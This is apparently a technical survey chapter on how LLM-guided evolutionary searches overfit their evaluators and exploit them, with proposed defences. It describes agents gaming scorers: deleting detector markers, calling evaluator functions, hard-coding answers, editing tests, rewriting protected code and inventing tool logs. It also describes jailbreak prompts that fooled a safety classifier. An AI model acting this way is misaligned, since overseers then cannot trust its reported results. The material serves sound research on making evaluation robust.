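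In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves candidates outside the range where the measure tracks the goal. Suppose an evaluator rewards short patches because, among ordinary patches, the short ones tend to be more focused. A search that minimises length will find one-line patches that hide the symptom. A discount estimated from ordinary patches would not have predicted this, so the extremal form is harder to anticipate. It can also affect searches that screen candidates with a predictor that uses little compute. *WINGBENCH* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested optimisers that design aircraft wings using a learned model of airflow. The model often predicted strong results for unusual wings on which the full simulation failed to return a valid score.

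*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises causal Goodhart as the case where the measure and the goal are correlated but raising one does not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers are both long and good. Similarly, a coding agent that understands a bug produces both a correct patch and a thorough explanation. If a judging model rewards thorough explanations, a mutation that lengthens them raises the score without fixing more bugs.

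Adaptation to a reused search set probably fits best here too. Ordinary agents pass those 60 tasks because they are skilled, but a memorised hint can let an agent pass them without skill. For example, in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) ran GEPA on hard command-line tasks. The agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and to 195 after a second round, mostly through lessons named after particular tasks. After the first round, the agent had gained 8.3 points on the tasks it had trained on, but on a larger set that added new tasks it scored 54.5%, against 56.8% for the original agent. The text of the prompt is better evidence of memorisation than this small drop, which may amount to one or two attempts. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work for a company whose optimiser came out ahead in the comparison.

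In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the measure. A coding agent, for example, might infer from its environment how the evaluator scores it and look for a way to change the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied in 2022 too weak to do this but expected that later ones might be capable of it.

### A search that fitted six models

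A small search in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows adaptation almost in isolation. The project measures how fast agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. To make testing cheaper, Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to pick 32 of the 107 tasks and predict a model's score on the full set from its results on those 32. They had a coding agent write and revise methods for doing this.

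The coding agent had the recorded results of six models. For each method it proposed, the evaluator fitted the method to five of them, measured the prediction error on the sixth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The agent received only the resulting error. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested each method on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The evaluator used recorded results, so there was no new run-to-run luck to select for, and rerunning the best method would have given 0.01 again. Leaving out one model at a time did not help either, because the same six models were used in every round. The methods had to match only 12 numbers (two kinds of score for each of six models), and there are far more ways to choose 32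 tasks from 107 than are needed to match them all.

This was a single search with a single held-out model, so the rise from 3.90 to 4.00 does not show that the search did any harm. The search used the same loop as a search over agents, but it evolved methods for choosing tasks. The near-perfect validation error is a warning sign, because when a score approaches its best possible value much faster than expected, overfitting or a fault in the evaluator is a more likely explanation than success.

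### A proxy near its ceiling

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, observed a worse outcome, in which performance on real DNA fell while the search score kept rising. Smith had language-model agents write programs to find the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. During the search, the programs were scored on 15 synthetic test cases. Afterwards, Smith ran saved programs from every stage on real DNA for 53 proteins, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

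In the run with the steepest fall, an early program scored 0.816 on the wider benchmark and one from the middle of the run scored 0.844. A late program scored 0.699, although it had been tuned to nearly the maximum on the synthetic cases. In three open-source evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, programs from the middle of the runs also did well on real DNA, but the final programs, despite near-perfect search scores, got 0.58 to 0.60 or found no patterns at all.

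In one round of selection under the normal model, a larger pool makes the winner's score more misleading, but its true quality still rises or at worst stays level, so luck alone does not explain a fall in true quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pushing a measure further depends on the tails of the gap between the measure and the goal. It eventually becomes useless if very large gaps are rare enough, but it can become harmful if the gaps have long tails, because the highest scores increasingly belong to candidates with enormous gaps.

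Smith then tested whether repeated revision caused the failure, using two pools of programs, each written by an agent in one attempt. In both pools, programs with higher search scores did better on real DNA over most of the range. Smith drew programs at random and kept the one with the best search score. In the first pool, the chosen program did worse on real DNA as the number of draws grew, because larger draws were more likely to include the pool's highest-scoring program, which failed badly on real DNA. Selection therefore reproduced the failure without any revision. In the second pool, which contained no such program, the chosen program's results on real DNA improved with more draws and then levelled off.

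The decline in the first pool thus depended heavily on one bad program, and the study covers only one main model and one problem. But one such program is enough to mislead a search that keeps whichever candidate scores highest. An archive offers some protection because it keeps the better programs from the middle of the run, so someone can still test them on a more realistic measure.

### Budgeting for tasks, repeats and fresh checks

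The table uses the earlier example's mix of easy, hopeless and uncertain tasks to show how to divide a testing budget. The second column gives the amount by which luck is expected to raise the best score among 80 equally good candidates tested on the same tasks. The third gives the standard error from the choice of tasks, which raises or lowers all the scores together.

| Tests per candidate | Luck in the best score | Error from the choice of tasks |
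|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, once each | 9.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 60 tasks, four times each | 4.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 240 tasks, once each | 4.5 points | 2.6 points |

For the same number of runs, adding new tasks reduces the effect of luck as much as repeating old ones, and it also makes the sample more representative. A candidate would then have to memorise more quirks to raise its score much. Repeats make sense when good tasks are scarce. To estimate how much luck will inflate the best score among 80 candidates, the designer can run the starting program about ten times on the search set and multiply the standard deviation of its scores by 2.4. If the result is larger than the improvements the search is meant to find, the candidates will need more testing than planned.

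Testing every candidate four times as much would be too expensive for most agent searches. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of \$350 for 60 tasks, 80 candidates with 240 runs each would cost \$112,000. Staged testing avoids this by giving the extra runs to the leaders. A good time to rescore a candidate is when it takes the lead, before the search makes many mutations of it because of a lucky score. Tian and colleagues reran each accepted harness four times and used the new average as the threshold for the next round. They also ran competing versions on the same machine on the same night where they could, since an unchanged agent's score could change by 5 points between nights.

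The new score should replace the winning one. Averaging over all 200 tasks, as in the last stage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests, leaves 30% of the luck from the first 60. For the 80 equal candidates with separate tasks, that still inflates the winner's score by almost 5 points.

More careful measurement may not produce a better agent. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, such as choosing a rewrite on half the items and confirming it on the other half. Over whole runs, these rules did no better than accepting any change that scored higher, and may have done slightly worse. Drawing new items for every generation did not raise the final gain either, though they tried this in only one setting with three runs.

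Fresh tasks reliably make the reported result more accurate. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items not used in selection, which took about a tenth of the resources used by the search with 16 items. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

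*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. It freezes a shortlist of candidates when the search ends, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two. It uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure the weighted result, which gives an estimate with a confidence interval. The estimate is for the weighted shortlist, not the single winner. With the settings in the paper's main experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about a tenth more weight, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average.

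In the example above, if someone uses 60 fresh tasks to choose among five equally good finalists, the top scorer's result will again be about 4 points too high. The chosen agent then needs one more test, alongside the starting program, on tasks not used in any earlier decision.

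## How evolved programs exploit their evaluators

Testing on new tasks does not correct for an evaluator exploit, because the same faulty scoring produces the same false gain. Most documented exploits come from one of four defects: the evaluator does not check some property of the output, the candidate can access the evaluator or its rules, the candidate can mislead a judging model, or the evaluator relies on evidence that the candidate itself produces. None of these requires a program designed to cheat, because the search keeps even a faulty mutation if it happens to raise the score.

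### Outputs with an unchecked property

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed the logs of 600 searches across three search methods and five problems. They reran the leading programs where the logs could not show whether the programs had done the task. One problem was to schedule 300 database transactions for high throughput. The best program found by the AdaEvolve method scored about five times as high as the best program that the same model wrote without any search, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scorer measured throughput but did not count the transactions, and Oved and colleagues found the fault by counting them.

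Cheng and colleagues found a similar defect when they evolved a load balancer for a language model that divides its work among many smaller networks, called experts. The program had to spread the experts' work evenly over a set of GPUs. One program balanced the load well by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero, which left little work to balance. The evaluator did not check that every expert still received its share of the work.

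One instructive case came from an ordinary programming error. As a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, which can grow larger than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that discard most of this cache while preserving the model's accuracy. Each program ranked the stored tokens by importance and was supposed to return only the top few. In two of four runs, a mutation deleted the short piece of code that shortened the ranked list, so the program returned every token and discarded none.

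A program that did no compression became the best in its run because the evaluator checked the model's answers but not how many tokens the program had kept. It scored 95.6 on a test of long prompts, in a setting where it should have discarded 88% of the memory. The model scored 95.7 without any compression. Because the two scores were so close, Poudel and colleagues became suspicious, and they found the fault by inspecting which tokens the programs kept.

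Some false scores are easier to spot. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, asked their system, Vesper, to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 and to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The circles may not overlap, so their total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum to

$$\sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

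The best known circle packings score about 2.636. Some evolved programs scored more than 10 billion, so they had got past whatever check the evaluator made on the layout. Oved and colleagues also used a circle-packing problem, but their scorer validated the output and no exploit won, so the opportunity came from the evaluator rather than the problem.

Oved et al. and Poudel et al. both rescored their results after finding the defects. Each transaction score in the table is expressed as a multiple of the score that independent sampling achieved with the same number of tokens.

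| Search | Score with the defect | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| Transaction scheduling, OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Transaction scheduling, EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| KV cache, one run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| KV cache, another run | 95.6 | 27.0 |

The two corrections measure different things. For transaction scheduling, Oved and colleagues replaced each false winner with the best program that scheduled everything, so the new score reflects the best valid program the search found. AdaEvolve's apparent lead over the other methods disappeared. For the KV cache, Poudel and colleagues restored the missing code and retested the same programs, which shows how well the false winners actually performed. One was mediocre and the other very poor, although the original evaluator had scored them equally. A policy from the same project that did discard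 the memory scored 84.6.

### Candidates that can reach the evaluator or its rules

A candidate program usually runs on the same machine as the code that scores it, and sometimes in the same process, where it may be able to call the scoring code. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) describes a case from CloudCast, a problem in which a program must plan how to copy data cheaply between cloud providers. The program is supposed to work out a good plan from the network's prices, but some evolved programs looked for the evaluator's functions while running, used them to score several plans, and submitted the best one.

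The CloudCast score was $1/(1 + \text{cost})$, with the cost in dollars. Genuine programs stopped improving at about 0.01, a cost of \$99, while those that used the evaluator to choose between plans typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than \$66. Sakarvadia and colleagues noticed the exploit when they read the programs, and they then excluded every CloudCast score above 0.015. The evaluation had no barrier between the candidate program and the scoring code. In real use, these programs would have no evaluator and therefore no way to choose between plans.

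A candidate can also disable a rule without calling the evaluator. Cheng and colleagues describe an evolved program that bypassed a memory limit. The limit was undefined, which triggered an error, and the program caught the error and carried on. Catching errors is normal practice, so a reviewer might easily miss that it removed a constraint here.

In other cases, the mutating model can edit code that its designer meant to protect. Poudel and colleagues later ran a longer search in which comments in the program marked the token-selection code as off limits. They assumed that OpenEvolve would enforce these comments, but its standard prompt did not mention them and its editing code did not reject changes outside the permitted block. At iteration 1264, a mutation rewrote the protected code so that the program again returned every token. Because this output was still unchecked, the program scored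 95.6, the same as the uncompressed model.

Cheng and colleagues found that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make limited edits. They give no rates to support this. The finding is plausible because a full rewrite reproduces all the surrounding code, including any checks, which gives the model many more chances to change them.

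### Judging models that candidates can mislead

Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues, used MAP-Elites to evolve prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It aimed to find a model's weaknesses automatically instead of relying on people to try one attack at a time. The archive held many kinds of prompts, and a separate classifier scored each one by estimating the probability that the target model's answer was unsafe.

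In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, Samvelyan reports that the search also fooled the classifier. Mutations produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe. The search counted these prompts as successful attacks, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. Samvelyan gives no figure for the false gain. The evaluator had no independent check that an answer was harmful, and the team eventually replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compared answers.

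The search targeted inputs that make one model misbehave, and such inputs are also likely to confuse a second model trained on similar text. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and the measure that fails is the judging model.

A candidate can also mislead a model that sorts candidates rather than scoring them. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and stores them in an archive based on MAP-Elites. Each cell represents a combination of ten programming skills, and a language model labels each puzzle to assign it to a cell. In one experiment that began with only three puzzles in the archive, the generating model started adding comments to simple code, claiming that the puzzle required skills such as tree traversal when it did not. The labelling model repeated these claims, and most cells filled up.

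The false gain in ACES was in variety. An archive that covers many cells looks like a successful search, and checking only whether the code worked would not have revealed the defect, because the code did work. Pourcel and colleagues, who built ACES, removed the problem by showing the labelling model the code without the comments. Any archive that uses a model's descriptions to measure variety has the same weakness, even if tests set the score.

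### Evidence that the candidate produces

Oved and colleagues found another defect in CloudCast. Its simulator calculated a plan's cost from prices in the candidate's own submission instead of the prices in the network it had supplied. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and pass the delivery check, but be assigned a fraction of its true cost. Rerunning the program gave the same low cost, and only comparing the submitted network with the original exposed the error.

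One such plan led the results for the search method EvoX. Removing it reduced the method's advantage over independent sampling from 8% to 5%, so the false gain was too small to look suspicious on a chart. If Sakarvadia and colleagues used the same simulator, the defect may also explain part of the jump they saw, because a program that tests many plans against the evaluator will favour any plan whose cost the evaluator underestimates.

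The fullest account of this kind of exploit comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside their coding agent, sometimes stopped calling its tools when its context became very long. Instead, it wrote a command and invented output as plain text. One log showed six tests of a change to Django, a web framework, all passing in 0.001 seconds, although the agent had not run any tests. The invented log remained in the agent's context, and Sakana AI explains that the agent later treated its changes as having passed.

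These invented logs did not directly raise the agent's benchmark score, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code and does not use the agent's reports about tests. Sakana AI presents the logs as an example of reward hacking, but they are better described as a fault in the agent. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this fault by evolving agents against a new score.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered three enough because an agent that invents tool output on one task is likely to do so on others. To detect invented output, the agent's code added special markers to the record of every real tool call. If a marker appeared in text the model had written, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point on each task for avoiding such imitations. If it avoided them entirely, it could earn up to one more point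 for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

The agents could not see the checking functions when they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no counts. Hiding the functions did not protect the markers used as evidence, because the agent's own code produced them and every mutation could change that code. The agents were told to leave the markers alone, but the system did not enforce this.

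The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors first improved the record of tool calls so that the agent could better recognise invented ones. They then tried several remedies, including deleting a claimed tool call from the text if no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a genuine but incomplete solution. Deleting the text may also remove the markers that the detector looks for, so the score could overstate the improvement. But it does stop the agent from reading a false test result and building on it.

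Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The change that produced this score replaced the markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result. The model could still invent tool output, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the detector found nothing. In the published code, the new lines look like routine tidying, with a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers. It is unclear from the code alone whether the model meant to defeat the check or preferred a neater format, but the score would have been the same either way.

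Sakana AI says that the system's record of every change allowed the researchers to catch the exploit quickly. But the record does not label exploits, so a person still has to suspect one and understand what the edited code was for. This case was unusually easy to catch because the agent had a perfect score and its lineage contained only two changes, one of which broke an explicit instruction. A reviewer would have much less reason to look for an exploit that gained three extra tasks out of 60 in a long lineage. Tracing also happens after the evaluator has rewarded the change. Sakana AI accepts that preventing such attempts needs more work.

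### How one exploit spreads through a population

In an evolutionary search, a false score is more than a reporting error that someone can correct, because it also affects which programs the search produces next. Suppose an archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine holds ten agents that legitimately score 40% and one that scores 95% through an exploit, and none has any children. The system's parent-selection rule will choose the exploiting agent in 27% of draws, compared with 9% if it also scored 40%.

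Now suppose the exploiting agent has four children that inherit the exploit, four of the agents without the exploit have one child each, and every child has the same score as its parent. The five exploiting agents make up about a quarter of the archive but now receive 56% of the draws. The rule's penalty for having children does little to stop this, because each child that inherits the exploit enters the archive with a high score and full weight.

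In the worst run on transaction scheduling, Oved and colleagues found the same exploit in the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs, and over a third of all candidates had the same false score. The exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive in only three of the 120 runs on this problem. But people usually run a search several times and report the best result, so one such run in forty is enough to determine the published score.

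Exploits also displace good programs. By iteration 1073 of their longer run, Poudel and colleagues' search had found a program that scored 90.7 on its main test, within about half a point of the best policy from their other work. The program that returned every token then scored 95.6 and replaced it. The researchers could recover the earlier program from their records and report it, but the search had continued without it. MAP-Elites can lose good programs in the same way, separately in each cell, because a program with a falsely high score replaces whatever legitimate candidate was there. Islands delay the spread until they exchange their best members, which are then likely to include the exploit.

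*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a population can converge on a near-perfect exploit of a flaw in its score. Results from Vesper show that this is not inevitable. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran it with its stronger model and no exploit detector, scores above 10 billion entered the archive. After they removed the impossible scores, the best valid packing scored 2.63599, matching the best found with a detector. One possible reason is that Vesper used five islands and drew 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs, so valid programs kept producing offspring. There were only two runs per setting, so the result may also be due to lucky timing of the exploits.

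### Whether stronger models find more exploits

Vesper also provides the most direct comparison between models. Ishibashi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini the same budget of 40 million tokens per run. A separate agent read each program and rejected any that appeared to exploit the evaluator. It rejected 16.6% of the stronger model's programs when that model had access to a database of earlier attempts, and 7.8% without the database. It rejected none of the weaker model's programs in either setting.

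The weaker model wrote fewer programs, but this does not explain the difference. Without the database it averaged 101 programs per run, so a rate of 7.8% would have produced about eight exploits per run. Its runs without a detector also contained no impossible scores. But the comparison covers only one problem, two models and two runs per setting. The detector used the weaker model, which may have missed subtle exploits or rejected legitimate programs.

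The result may have a more specific cause. Both models came close to the best known packing, and beyond that point almost the only way to score much higher is to exploit the evaluator. A stronger model may find the exploit as well as the good packing, while a weaker one finds only the packing. The difference could be smaller on a problem with more room to improve the score legitimately.

Evidence from reinforcement learning, where the reward changes a model's weights, is mixed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon of the game NetHack. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters take on random appearances. The scorer accepted one that looked like the Oracle, so the agent appeared to succeed in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods. Those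 methods had never discovered this exploit, and the researchers suspect that guidance from a language model had made their agent better at exploring.

By contrast, *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains models to do machine-learning engineering, found the most exploits among its smaller early models. On difficult tasks, these models shuffled the contents of the sample answer file supplied with the task and submitted the result. They could probably score higher with an empty answer in the right format than with a real attempt. Similarly, Dharna and colleagues report that an agent trained on a broad range of Minecraft videos exploited a glitch that made the game appear to give it an item it had not crafted. A version trained specifically on the opening minutes of play, where people craft those items properly, did not do this.

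These cases suggest that a more capable model can recognise more weaknesses in an evaluator, but can also score honestly on tasks where a weaker model could score only by exploiting the evaluator. Poudel and colleagues expect models that reason before answering to follow unenforced rules more often than the non-reasoning model they used, but they did not test this. Even if they are right, a rule that a model usually follows offers limited protection in a search with thousands of mutations, because one violation can be enough.

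Whether a search produces exploits depends on more than the model. Oved and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5-mini, for all three search methods in their main comparison. On transaction scheduling, exploits won for AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve, but all forty of EvoX's winning programs scheduled every transaction. Exploits can also arise without a language model. In a 2001 experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, Wilke and colleagues evolved simple self-copying programs and tested each mutant separately, discarding any that copied itself faster than its parent. Through random mutation and selection, the programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves until the test was over.

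### Properties outside the score

A search can also damage an agent without exploiting the evaluator. Selection acts only on differences in score, so it does not protect properties that the evaluator doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits qualities such as safety and robustness, self-modification could make an agent worse in those respects over successive generations. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* adds that selection may actively remove safety features, because many of them reduce performance.

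In an invented example, a coding agent asks for confirmation before it deletes files. The extra step makes it miss the time limit on 3 of 60 tasks, so it scores 40%, while a mutant without the step scores 45%. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule, the mutant is 1.4 times as likely to become a parent if neither agent has children. The evaluator works as designed and the mutant's passes are real, but the score doesn't measure whether an agent protects files from unwanted deletion.

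A safeguard that does not lower an agent's score can also disappear, although more slowly. If each mutation has a 2% chance of breaking it and no test detects the damage, a lineage of 20 mutations has a 33% chance of losing it. Selection removes agents with a broken tool that the benchmark uses, because they score lower, but it does not remove agents with a broken safeguard that none of the tasks needs.

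A case from reinforcement learning shows the first of these mechanisms in a real machine. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller trained to keep the plasma inside a fusion reactor stable. It succeeded, but by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists feared the machine might break and asked the team not to use the controller again. They knew to avoid those coils, but the training objective had never included this. The team then removed the controller's access to the coils and retrained it.

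Poudel and colleagues measured a different kind of loss. At 88% compression, their best policy scored 84.6 on the long-prompt test that guided its development, while an older handwritten policy scored 42.2. On multiple-choice questions about whole books, however, the older policy answered 36% correctly, close to the 40% achieved without compression, while the new one answered only 10% correctly. Poudel and colleagues treat these book results as exploratory. The researchers also wrote the version that started the final search, and evolution added only about 0.2 points to its score. The results therefore do not show that selection caused the loss, but they do show that a policy can score well on the test that guided its development and still do much worse than an older policy on another task.

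There is less evidence about the safety of evolved agents. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its own code and found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. Such a review could miss a gradual decline in safety, which would appear only if someone ran the same safety tests on the starting agent and its descendants. Reviewing the code also becomes harder as it grows, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to follow.

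## Protecting, checking and changing the evaluator

Most of the exploits described so far depended on access to the scoring code or its data, or on a requirement that the evaluator did not check. A designer can close many of these gaps before the search starts. This usually takes less work than finding an exploit later, because by then the search has generated new programs from those that use it.

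### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents may rewrite everything in their workspace, but a small fixed program outside it, the trusted runtime, checks the proofs, computes the scores and manages the tasks.

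When an agent claims to have proved a theorem, the runtime runs Lean again on the text of the proof, using its own statement of the task, before giving any credit. It rejects proofs that contain top-level Lean commands, which an agent could use to substitute a different theorem. It also rejects proofs that contain `sorry` or `admit`, which make Lean accept a step without proof. The agents' code runs in separate processes on a copy of the workspace. If the runtime detects a change to its own files, it reverts or rejects the change and records it.

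These measures were worth taking because Lean was already a strict checker. The same measures would stop a coding agent from tampering with its tests, but they would not fill gaps in those tests.

Another way to keep answers from an agent is to add them to the environment only after it has finished, as *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) does with its reference answers and grading tests. The task descriptions also forbid looking up published solutions, but an agent with internet access could ignore this instruction.

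Isolating agents from one another does not protect the evaluator. Vesper, the circle-packing system, gives each agent its own working copy of the code so that agents running in parallel don't overwrite each other's files. But each copy includes the evaluation code as well as the algorithm. In a setup like this, the official score should come from a separate copy of the evaluation code that no agent can edit.

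The evaluator should also write its own logs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent got a perfect score for avoiding invented tool calls by deleting the markers that the detector looked for, which it could do because its own code produced them. If the sandbox had recorded each command as it ran, deleting the markers would not have affected the score.

The search engine also has to enforce the limits of the editable code. Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines to OpenEvolve that would reject any edit outside the marked blocks, and a sentence in the prompt stating the rule. They have drafted part of this for their own starting programs.

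### Checking the whole output

After Poudel and colleagues found programs that kept every token in memory, they added a check that each program returns exactly as many tokens as its budget allows, with no repeats and no positions outside the prompt. The evaluator applies this check at every stage and labels a violation as invalid output rather than giving it a low score. The check would have stopped both of the exploits they found, although only one involved protected code. A ban on deleting that line would have left other ways to return too many tokens.

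Their check is looser for policies that keep or discard tokens in blocks. The positions must still be valid and unique, but the block selector determines how many the program keeps. If a mutation could change the selector, a program could apparently keep everything again and still pass.

A designer can find most of the necessary checks by writing one for each requirement in the task description. For the problems in the previous section, the evaluator would confirm that the schedule contains all 300 transactions, that every expert still receives its share of the work, and that the network in a submitted plan matches the one supplied.

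### Reviewing candidates during the run

Some defects will survive these checks, so someone has to monitor the scores. A candidate needs inspection if its score exceeds a known limit, matches a reference value suspiciously closely, or improves on its parent's by far more than noise would explain. For the 60 tasks in the invented example, the standard error of the difference between parent and child was 5.5 points, so it would be reasonable to inspect any candidate that gained more than about 17 points. The error-catching prompt in that example added only 10 points, so this threshold would have missed it.

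It is therefore safer to inspect every candidate that takes the lead. Among 80 equally good candidates tested in random order, only about five would ever do so. A search that makes real progress has more leaders, but usually still few enough for a person to read.

In Vesper, the second agent described earlier reviews every program after the evaluator scores it, and programs the agent flags cannot become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues report how many programs the agent flagged, but not how many of those were legitimate or how many exploits it missed.

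Ishibashi and colleagues say that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but their scores do not show this. The best valid packings scored 2.63599 and 2.63110 with the reviewer, and 2.63599 in both settings without it. Reviewing also used tokens, and with the stronger model the searches produced about a quarter fewer programs. On this problem, a rule rejecting any score above 2.88, the limit set by the area of the square, would have caught the impossible scores with almost no computation. A reviewer is more useful where no such limit exists, but they tested theirs only on circle packing, where the search evolves a solution and not an agent.

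A reviewer that decides which candidates can become parents becomes part of the evaluator, so the search will favour exploits that the reviewer misses. When the reviewer finds an exploit, the designer should therefore fix the scoring code as well as remove the candidate, and should keep the reviewer's reasons out of the mutating model's prompt.

### What each detector misses

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting exploits by coding agents. It gave OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI 154 hard programming problems. The agents could read and edit the script that ran the tests and most of the test cases, so they could copy the expected answers into their solutions or change the tests.

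The tests were clear for 145 of the problems. The other nine had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem description. The detectors were a held-out set of up to ten tests per problem, a monitor that reported any change to the test files, and several judging models that read the finished solution. People reviewed the cases that any detector flagged.

| Detector | What it missed | What it wrongly flagged |
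|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Three solutions that used shortcuts and passed every test | Four legitimate solutions that each failed one held-out test |
| File monitor | Hard-coded answers, which leave the test files unchanged | Six deletions of the test script by an agent whose solutions were correct |
| GPT-5 as judge | No known case on clear problems, two on the others | One solution to a clear problem, two on the others |

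Held-out tests come from the same source as the visible ones, so they often have the same gaps. Three shortcuts passed because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. Some hard-coded solutions also failed the visible tests, so a study that examines only successful solutions would miss them.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that judging models were highly effective on clear problems and that held-out tests added little, but the evidence is thin. By their reported rates, Codex and Claude Code hard-coded answers to only four of the clear problems. A judge that missed a third of such cases would still catch all four about one time in five. People checked only a sample of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so an exploit that every detector missed would probably have counted as legitimate. Shao and colleagues' judge, described earlier, caught 29 of 38 copied solutions, which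 may be a more realistic rate.

The comparison also shows the value of repairing tasks before a search. Codex hard-coded answers to four of the nine faulty problems but only one of the 145 clear ones. If the tests reject correct solutions, hard-coding may be the only way to pass.

No search had selected these agents for high scores, so each detector would probably miss a larger share of exploits among evolved candidates.

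### Returning less of the score

Feedback can carry the answers out of an evaluator that candidates cannot reach. Suppose that a search uses a set of $n$ tasks, and that all the feedback it receives from them could take at most $N$ different forms. The search can then end in at most $N$ different candidates, whatever the tasks turn out to be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured score of every one of them is within

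$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. The less the feedback can say, the smaller $N$ is and the less the search can adapt to the particular tasks.

People can reuse a held-out set if their choices depend on it only through a channel that carries little information. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) traces this result to work by Dwork and colleagues in 2015, which includes the reusable holdout. In the same year, Blum and Hardt applied the idea to machine-learning competitions with a leaderboard called the Ladder, which updates the best score only when a new submission beats it and rounds the score it publishes.

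Bertran and colleagues' version returns only one bit, indicating whether the new submission beat the best so far. With 50 submissions, about 14 million possible histories end in a seventh improvement. On 5,000 validation items, the formula guarantees that the first score is within 2.4 percentage points of the truth and the seventh within 4.7.

Agent searches have far fewer tasks. With 60 tasks, 80 candidates and up to five improvements, the same calculation gives a margin of about 40 points for the fifth improvement, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 3,900 tasks, which would cost nearly \$23,000 per candidate at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price.

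The guarantee also requires that the tasks influence every choice in the search only through those bits. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents using the full scores of all archived agents, so hiding the scores from the mutating model would not meet this requirement. Limiting feedback may still reduce overfitting in such a search, but the guarantee would not apply.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether less feedback hurts the results by having Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, including images, census records and text. Each agent edited a training program, trained a model and submitted it for validation. On held-out data for all eight datasets, agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those that saw full scores.

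However, the agents that saw full scores did not overfit noticeably either, so the experiment shows that one-bit feedback did little harm, but not that it prevented overfitting. These agents were also developing models rather than better agents, and most of the validation sets held between 5,000 and 50,000 items. A search over agents might suffer more from not seeing full scores, because with 60 tasks, noise can easily cause a real improvement to get a "no".

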